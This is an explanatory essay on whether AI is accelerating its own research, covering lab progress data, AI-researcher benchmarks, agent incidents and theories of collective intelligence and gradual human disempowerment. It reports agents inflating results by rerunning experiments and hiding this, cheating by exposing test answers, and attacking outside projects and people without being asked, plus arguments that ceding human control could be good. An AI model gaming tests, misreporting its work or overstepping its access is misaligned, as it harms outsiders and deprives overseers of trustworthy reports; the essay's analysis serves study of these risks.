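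Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's researchers used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. Kahn describes this as research output, but OpenAI calls it effort, and a day an agent works on a failed idea still counts. Use of agents also varies widely among researchers. The median researcher spent more than 600 dollars a day on running them, and one in ten spent about 7,000 dollars or more.

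In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). With that failure rate, the agents would still need considerable supervision. OpenAI also warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably not keep up with its activity figures.

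### Whether progress has accelerated

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR estimated that the speed of Anthropic's progress had about doubled. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure is 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

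Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Some of the acceleration shows up only in models Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump in early 2026, with no lasting change in pace.

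Whether AI caused the acceleration is still more uncertain. METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. But companies also use compute for experiments, and one whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this:

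software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. Doubling the labour alone would make it only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. AI would then account for 46% of the extra speed, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. The distinction between labour and compute matters because a software intelligence explosion has to keep going without more chips.

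The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody credited coding agents, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models began a similarly faster rate of improvement in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reasoning a year later. Each company's rate of improvement has jumped only once, and a second doubling at either would be much harder to explain this way.

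### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI released a record that goes back to 2022. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the developers reward success. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other techniques only make use of the intelligence that comes from pretraining, so loss is the best single measure to track. OpenAI therefore tested 13 of its models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

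*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is a more intuitive measure of the same thing. A model with a perplexity of 3 is as unsure about the next token as someone choosing between three equally likely options. If OpenAI's figures are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it.

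This is the most striking sign of acceleration that any laboratory has published, but there are reasons for caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the code sample was small and that the results may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models became far more capable in that time, mainly through reinforcement learning, and almost none of that improvement shows up in the loss record. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

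The break may also be a recovery from that flat period. In the LessWrong comment *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied two years of human research and used accumulated spare compute, the loss would fall steeply without any help from AI systems doing research. gw doesn't insist that this happened but thinks any other explanation would have to be more convincing.

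Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Anthropic has released its own loss curve, and it also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

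### Tests of AI as a researcher

These records show how fast models improve, but not whether AI could do the research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested this directly. The test was based on a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the technique, had to discover something as good. Each had to come up with an idea, program it, test it and improve it, with 3,000 hours of processor time and no Internet access.

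Neither method came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gains, but it slowed training, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Even a useless method can appear to beat the baseline this way. If its scores vary randomly around the baseline, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above it. Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

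Newer models have improved on this result, but the conclusion hasn't changed. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably read the paper during training, so the test could no longer show whether they would have had the idea themselves. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published technique without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried the same thing but gave up after several failed experiments. Even the models that knew the technique couldn't match the published result, and neither could Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper, so coming up with the idea wasn't the agents' only difficulty. This is only one task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

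Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two questions from unpublished human research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Epoch has also tested AI on its own everyday work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, when their successors were available, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

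Cheating makes such scores even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

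This is a direct problem for recursive self-improvement. A loop that keeps whichever changes get the best scores will also keep changes that only exploit the test. If the same system designs the changes and reports the results, people have to check its work closely and lose much of the time they hoped to save.

### Automated safety research

AI has done best at safety research when people have already decided how to score the results. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model scored 0% if it did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves,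 but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues extended this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to make small open models less prone to ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This supports Lermen's point that automation helps most with the parts of safety research that have clear scores. It also gives some reason for hope, because thousands of AI agents can work on any failure that people learn to measure.

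Deciding what to work on is much harder to automate. The TASTE test, which Baig, Joren and Benton introduced in August 2026, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. A model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experts prefer. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a model whose true rate is 60% could easily score anywhere between 50% and 70%, so the results don't prove that judgement has got worse. But they show no sign of improvement, although the newer models are much better at mathematics and programming. Laboratories could therefore end up with excellent automated safety researchers that need people to tell them which problems matter.

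### Agents that exceeded their authority

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in two separate tests attacked outsiders without being asked to. In the better-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kahn reports that OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models. In early September it emerged that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that the company had not disclosed this.

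The other case took place at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a July test of cyber abilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. The institute had given the model Internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, a setup ordinary users would not have had.

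The institute investigated by replaying the scenario, and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Yet when the institute asked about such an attack separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. Thorstad overlooks this gap between a model's answers and its actions when arguing from GPT-4o's sensible answers about curing cancer. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much their behaviour has improved.

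These cases show that agents may treat other people's property as a means to a good score, and that the barriers around a test can fail. They partly fit the argument about instrumental goals, since breaking into a platform helped with a goal that had nothing to do with power. But nothing in either case suggests the agents tried to keep power afterwards or resist being switched off. People discovered what had happened, stopped it and studied it, so the loss of control was temporary.

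The incidents provide very little evidence about recursive self-improvement, because none of the agents redesigned itself or trained a successor. They could have done the same damage if progress in AI had stopped. The incidents still matter for self-improvement because similar agents now do research. An agent that will break into another company to pass a test might also interfere with the tests used to decide whether its successor is safe. Testing can keep the right goals in place over many generations of systems only if the systems don't interfere with it.

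Anthropic's warning system for automated research may also have been slow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

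### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from assistant to collaborator to independent researcher. One professor predicted that at that last stage people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them. The researchers disagreed about what would happen next, and academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

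The sample probably overstates concern. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to spend an hour on the subject are probably the ones who take it seriously. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers. But one prediction has held up well. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable systems for internal use, mostly to protect a competitive advantage or because compute is scarce. A year later, METR needed access to Anthropic's unreleased models to see the full acceleration.

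Forecasts made since then are more specific. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher that can choose its own questions by March 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic has estimated a 60% chance that AI will be able to develop its own successor without people by the end of 2028. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Clark and OpenAI have an interest in the technology's success, and Todd's method assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first. But forecasters have also erred by being too cautious. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate.

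### Has the singularity begun?

Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, has joined Altman in saying that the singularity has begun. Whether they are right depends on which of Yudkowsky's three claims they mean.

The evidence is strongest for accelerating change. AI helps to build AI, and progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, though the size and cause of the change are uncertain. The evidence looks weaker for the bolder claim that progress follows smooth curves which allow precise forecasts. Extending OpenAI's loss curve from 2025 would have given a badly wrong forecast for 2026.

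An intelligence explosion needs a self-sustaining chain reaction, and a single doubling of the pace doesn't establish one. People still choose the problems, judge the results and supply more compute every year.

The event horizon claim fits 2026 least well. It requires an intelligence beyond human understanding, but the best public models still fall short of the standard for an employee at Epoch, and reviewers could follow the models' work well enough to find the mistakes and the cheating. Models are now unpredictable in a milder way, because pretraining loss can fall along a known curve without showing what a model will be able to do at each point. When OpenAI published its chart, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where.

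## The intelligence explosion as a social process, and how a society could lose control of it

Altman and Musk think the singularity is beginning in laboratories that automate their own research. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all work with a research team at Google, agree in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that an intelligence explosion is "already here". But they consider the usual picture, in which one enormous mind improves itself until its intelligence is godlike, "almost certainly wrong". They expect intelligence to grow like a city, through the interactions of huge numbers of people and machines.

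Their short essay combines a claim about history, a forecast and a recommendation. The evidence for each is different, and the recommendation could be good advice even if the forecast is wrong.

### From primate groups to a trillion agents

According to Evans and colleagues, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of thinking together rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the whole economy, so in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe.

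This fits the last five thousand years well, because human brains have hardly changed in that time, but it fits the earlier steps less well. According to the theory that links primate intelligence to group size, life in larger groups favoured larger brains, so brains and social organisation developed together. Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees also suggests that better brains mattered.

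The forecast is that the next explosion will start from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results. The copies could do the same with their parts.

History supports this only weakly. People formed larger groups partly because they had no other way to become more capable, since nobody could enlarge a brain or copy an expert. AI developers can train a larger model and run a million copies of it. Growth inside one company's data centres is therefore at least as easy to imagine as growth across a whole society. A million copies with the same owner would still be under one company's control.

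Developers now align models mainly by training them on people's judgements of their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They recommend "institutional alignment" instead. A court works because judges, lawyers and jurors have defined roles, whoever fills them. AI agents could have defined roles too, and some would check others. Without such checks, financial regulators would have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to fight collusion between AI-assisted traders. An AI at the labour department could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could examine whether the government's risk assessments respect the constitution.

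These checks would be useful whether or not the explosion is plural, but they only work if the checkers differ. Suppose that three AI auditors each miss one violation in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one violation in a thousand gets past all three. But if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they all miss the same one in ten, so the second and third auditors add nothing.

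Evans and colleagues also insist that people stay involved. But a trillion agents would mean 125 for every person alive. If each agent needed one human decision an hour, each person would have to make about two decisions a minute, day and night, so machines would have to do nearly all the checking.

### Debate inside a single model

Part of the case for a plural explosion comes from an experiment that Evans and Agüera y Arcas helped carry out. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked why reasoning models do better than ordinary language models on hard problems. They argue that reasoning models learn to simulate a conversation between different points of view, a "society of thought".

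Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary models. They then used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for four signs of conversation in the written reasoning: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and attempts to reconcile them. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning, they found questions with answers, shifts and reconciliation 19 to 35 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1 than in its ordinary counterpart. In QwQ-32B, all four signs were 29 to 46 points more common. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included an objection to its own assumption about which molecule was involved, while the ordinary model's reasoning went straight on to a wrong answer.

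This comparison can't show that conversation *causes* better reasoning, so the researchers also intervened in a model directly. They used a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and a tool that separates a model's internal activity into 32,768 features that people can interpret. One feature responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They strengthened or weakened it while the model played Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

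| Surprise feature | Correct answers on 1,024 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the feature doubled the model's accuracy. It also produced more of all four conversational behaviours, and more checking and backtracking.

However, most of this gain seems to come from the surprise feature rather than from conversation in general. A randomly chosen conversational feature helped only about 4 percentage points more than a randomly chosen feature of another kind. Weakening the surprise feature made all four conversational behaviours rarer but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, a surprisingly small drop if the model's reasoning depends on internal debate. An "Oh!" might help simply by making the model recheck its last step. In the researchers' statistical model, about a fifth of the gain comes through checking and similar strategies,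 and the rest is a direct effect.

Their training experiments are more persuasive. A small model rewarded only for correct answers in the right format began to question itself and disagree with itself more often, although nobody rewarded it for doing so. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. In another test, Kim and colleagues first trained models on either dialogues or monologues about the same problems, all with correct answers, and then let them practise. After 40 steps of practice, the dialogue version of one model had reached 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%. For a second model, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. In at least one case, a model with no such preparation eventually caught up. Attempts to reconcile different views hardly increased during training, so the simulated voices mostly competed and did not learn to combine their views.

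Evans and colleagues write that conversation "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The interventions were on small models, and the tasks were an arithmetic game and spotting false political headlines. For the large models, the link between conversation and accuracy is only statistical.

These voices are also very different from a society. They share one set of weights, have the same information and get the same reward when the answer is right. Members of a society have different interests, know different things and can lie to one another, and many institutions exist to deal with those problems. A Countdown answer is also easy to check, while the fairness of a tax system is not. Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether the model simulates a group of people or a single mind imagining a discussion.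 Their results are a good reason to train models to question their own reasoning, but little help in predicting whether billions of agents with different owners would cooperate.

### Plurality, patchworks and group agents

The economist Glen Weyl also rejects the picture of superintelligence as a separate machine. With Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, he led the writing of *Plurality* (2024), a book about technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. In a November 2025 talk, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, since corporations, democracies and religions can all do things that no individual can.

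Whether he is right depends on the definition of superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a much higher bar. Under its definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years using 2010 technology, which means it must outperform a large corporation.

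Weyl's more important claim is that AI systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems lose the feedback that would keep them stable. He thinks they also become less useful, because they don't fit into how people work. His positive example is *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement. Car makers gave factory workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which let them improve their own part of it. For politics, he recommends tools such as Polis, which Taiwan has used to show people how opinions cluster and what the clusters have in common.

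People would therefore have to choose plurality, whereas Evans and colleagues expect a plural explosion to happen anyway. If the safer design is also the more productive one, as Weyl argues, the choice looks easy. But his argument holds only while people contribute something that machines can't. If a factory one day improves faster without its workers' suggestions, its owner will have to choose between keeping their feedback and making more profit.

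Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have studied the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might emerge from many agents without anyone planning it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they call this a patchwork AGI. Their example is a financial report that no single agent could produce. One agent divides up the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The first agent then puts the report together.

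Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to grow because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies buy cheaper, specialised agents and connect them. Shared communication standards make this easier. If connecting agents becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than people can build safeguards for it. The case for specialists is weaker when single models can do more of the work. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not yet handle software tasks that take a person three hours, but OpenAI's agents now often manage research tasks of that length.

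A patchwork AGI could also appear without anyone noticing. A company can test a new model before release, but a network of agents forms without a release, so there is no obvious point at which to test it. Its abilities might build up slowly, or jump when someone adds a better program for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They also propose four layers of defence: the design of the markets in which agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. One design rule is to keep these markets apart from the open Internet, the real financial system and critical infrastructure. This would be difficult to enforce when agents earn most of their money in the real economy.

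People might be part of such a network without controlling it. Tomašev and colleagues describe a collective that sets its own objectives. Like Vinge's waking network and Heylighen's global brain, it would include humans, but only as contractors hired for narrow expert jobs or physical work.

Genewein and colleagues treat collectives as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Fully automated corporations could have aims that differ from those of the agents inside them. They could also avoid some of the problems of large human organisations. For example, an artificial chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, without the layers of managers a human one needs. Specialisation could also make the group more efficient, just as Einstein could work out general relativity because he didn't have to grow his own food. The group could then use the savings to add agents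 and specialise further, which would be another form of recursive self-improvement.

It is unclear how important this route to superintelligence will be. Human groups benefit when their members know different things, but many copies of one language model may or may not benefit in the same way. Today's teams of AIs gain mostly from doing many things at once. If the route does work, an intelligence explosion spread across many agents offers no protection against superintelligence, because the group itself becomes superintelligent.

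### Why institutions serve people

Evans and colleagues support their system of checks by appealing to the founders of the United States and citing the 1788 *Federalist* essay on checks and balances. That essay, usually attributed to James Madison, treats such checks as extra precautions and calls "a dependence on the people" the "primary control on the government".

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* what happens when that dependence disappears. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to function, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. The need for people is easy to overlook because every society has had it. AI could remove it, and deliberate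 control might then weaken as well.

Companies produce what people want because people earn wages and spend them. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households buy 70 of them. Output then grows to 1,000 units, mostly chips, power stations and services that automated companies sell to one another, while households still buy 70. People are no poorer, but their choices now direct 7% of production instead of 70%. This can happen even if no company wants it, because a company that keeps its human staff while its rivals automate may lose its customers.

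Culture depends on people because they create ideas, judge them and pass them on. Beliefs that ruin the people who hold them therefore tend to die out. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, the spread of an idea can depend less on how it affects people. Culture also shapes what people want, including whether they want to stay in charge. A society could come to regard human judgement as slow and irresponsible, and hand power to AI systems because it seems reasonable.

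States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil, to show what can happen when that need weakens. Governments that don't depend on taxing their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. A long general strike is a disaster for a government if taxes on wages make up 60% of its revenue, but if they make up only 5%, it can wait for the strike to end. Automated police and soldiers would remove another safeguard, because human ones sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

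The comparison with oil states also gives some reason for hope. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it still is. Good institutions can apparently survive a large income that doesn't come from taxpayers. But Norway still needed its people as teachers, nurses, soldiers and engineers, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state hardly needed people at all.

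Kulveit and colleagues think the three kinds of decline could reinforce one another. Today, people who lose power in one area can often use another to get it back. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for a new tax, and citizens with a bad government can publish criticism or pay for a campaign. If automated companies fund the campaigns, AI systems write most of the news and the state depends on those companies for its revenue, none of these remedies works well. They think people could then permanently lose their influence, and possibly be unable to get even what they need to live.

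The argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on an AI system resisting its owner. People could lose control of the systems as a whole even if each one did what its company or ministry asked.

### Good numbers and unclear boundaries

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar decline six years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and what people actually care about. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but trial and error is much less useful for helping that person work out whether the candidate would make society better.

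Christiano expects AI to widen this gap as it becomes more powerful. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report 600 of them. If the police make reporting harder and residents report only 400, recorded burglary falls by a third even though the number of burglaries hasn't changed. People can notice this and choose a better measure. But when the systems that produce the numbers become too complex for people to understand, people need other AI systems to check them, and those systems also optimize for something measurable. Investors, for example, might own shares in increasingly profitable companies but have advisers who make them feel that their money is affecting the world when it isn't.

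This decline has no obvious moment of failure, and people may grow richer for a while. Christiano also describes a more violent ending, in which training produces some systems that seek influence for themselves. They behave well while it benefits them and stop when a war or other crisis makes recovery impossible. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people might not be able to reverse such changes because, by then, most of those "doing anything in the world" would be AI systems that don't want to go back.

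Christiano worries that people could no longer tell whether a system serves them. The philosopher Susan Schneider adds that they might not know which system they are dealing with. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she expects AI services to join with their users into one or more global brains. She considers earlier versions of the idea, such as Heylighen's, too utopian. In her version, a person becomes part of the network by exchanging information with it, as people do when they scroll through a feed that adapts to what they look at. A company or government might keep control of such a network, or the network might develop its own goals.

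She calls the resulting difficulty the megasystem control problem. Each company tests its own product, but separate tests don't show how the products behave together, and no company or government has authority over all of them. A single app can also belong to several networks that use its data for different purposes, so even specialists may be unable to say which parts a network includes, and that makes it hard to switch off.

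Schneider has little evidence that such a system exists. One of her main examples is an experiment in which AI agents playing hide-and-seek learned to move and hoard objects, which is far from a worldwide network with its own goals. She accepts that a global brain might already exist without anyone being able to tell, which makes the claim almost impossible to test. But the control problem doesn't depend on a global brain, because two safe products can have harmful effects together without ever forming a mind. For example, if one shop's program always prices a book slightly above a rival's price, and the rival's program always prices it just below the first shop's, both prices can climb to absurd levels even though each program is working as designed.

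Schneider also worries that people may weaken their own abilities by letting chatbots do more of their thinking. They may also come to trust them as companions, while the companies that run the chatbots learn how to influence each user. She compares people in this situation to the proverbial frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter.

### Property, votes and AI advocates

Some critics think people could keep their influence without being needed. Retired people, for instance, often live well without working because they have savings or a right to a pension. If everyone owned a share of an automated economy, or received part of its tax revenue, human wealth could grow along with AI.

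The arithmetic favours this reply more than one might expect. Suppose that people own 99% of all capital, uncontrolled AI systems own 1%, and both earn 10% a year. If people spend half of their returns and the AI systems reinvest everything, the AI systems will own as much as people do after about 99 years. But during an intelligence explosion, returns could be far higher, and people would need to spend only a small part of them. If capital doubles every year and people spend a fixed amount each year, equal to 5% of their initial capital, their share never falls below 98.9%.

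Property could still fail to protect people in three ways. Many people own almost nothing, so secure property rights would help them only if someone first gave them property. Ordinary investors may also have no access to the companies that grow fastest. Above all, property is safe only as long as courts and police protect it. A worker who loses their savings can live on wages, but a person without wages would depend entirely on a state that no longer needs them. Retired people today are more secure, partly because the workers who support them have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

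People who lose their jobs also keep their votes, and with honest AI advisers they might use them better than voters do now. But a vote matters only if the organisations responsible for carrying out the result do so. Formal power can outlast real power by centuries. British tax officials still work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has almost no say in what they collect. However, the same history is partly evidence against a gradual loss of control, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II fled the country.

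Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that represent a person's interests and can keep up with automated companies and governments. Delegates could help with problems like the overfished lake, because they could negotiate thousands of agreements and check that everyone keeps to them. But they would not make people equal, since richer people could afford better delegates and reckless people could move faster by letting theirs act without supervision. It also matters whom the government's own systems obey. If they obey the president, one person gains enormous power that perhaps nobody would have if they obeyed the institution instead.

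Tom Davidson, who also worked on the growth models of automated research, makes a more radical objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, he argues, and well-aligned AI could be better in all these respects, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. He guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe than misaligned AI or a small group seizing extreme power. The guess depends partly on how one classifies the cases. If automated companies slowly push people aside because their AI systems give slightly too much weight to profit, the case fits both misalignment and gradual disempowerment.

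Matthew Barnett went further in his reply to Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. But the groups that replaced the aristocrats were also human. They needed food, clean air and somewhere to live, so a society that served them would also keep former aristocrats alive. An economy of machines might not need these things.

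Davidson also asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they appear. Mass unemployment would be easy to notice, and voters would probably demand action long before they lost the power to get it. The upheaval might also slow AI progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Strikes, new laws or a financial crisis could interrupt it.

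Such a response requires people to recognise the problem while they can still reverse it. While people still run its power stations, tax offices and army, a country can remove the machines, though with some losses. If it waits until the last people who knew how to run them have retired, it will need the machines' help to do so.

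## Whether groups of people and machines decide more wisely

A society needs good collective judgement to notice in time that it is losing control. Heylighen, Weyl, and Evans and colleagues all hope, for different reasons, that groups of people and machines will provide that judgement. Researchers have tested parts of this hope, mostly on questions with known answers. The results depend heavily on whether a group's members make different mistakes.

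### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic mathematical argument for trusting a majority in 1785. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and each voter independently has the same chance of choosing the right one. If that chance is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

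If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 such voters the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time. The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is more often wrong than right. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because of a common misconception, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

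Independence matters as much as competence, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors can reduce or even reverse the advantage of a majority vote. Suppose that on 30% of questions, all 101 voters copy one source that is also right 60% of the time. On those questions the whole vote is worth a single opinion, so the majority is right

0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 60% ≈ 87%

of the time. Adding more voters hardly helps, because even an infinite number would be right only 88% of the time.

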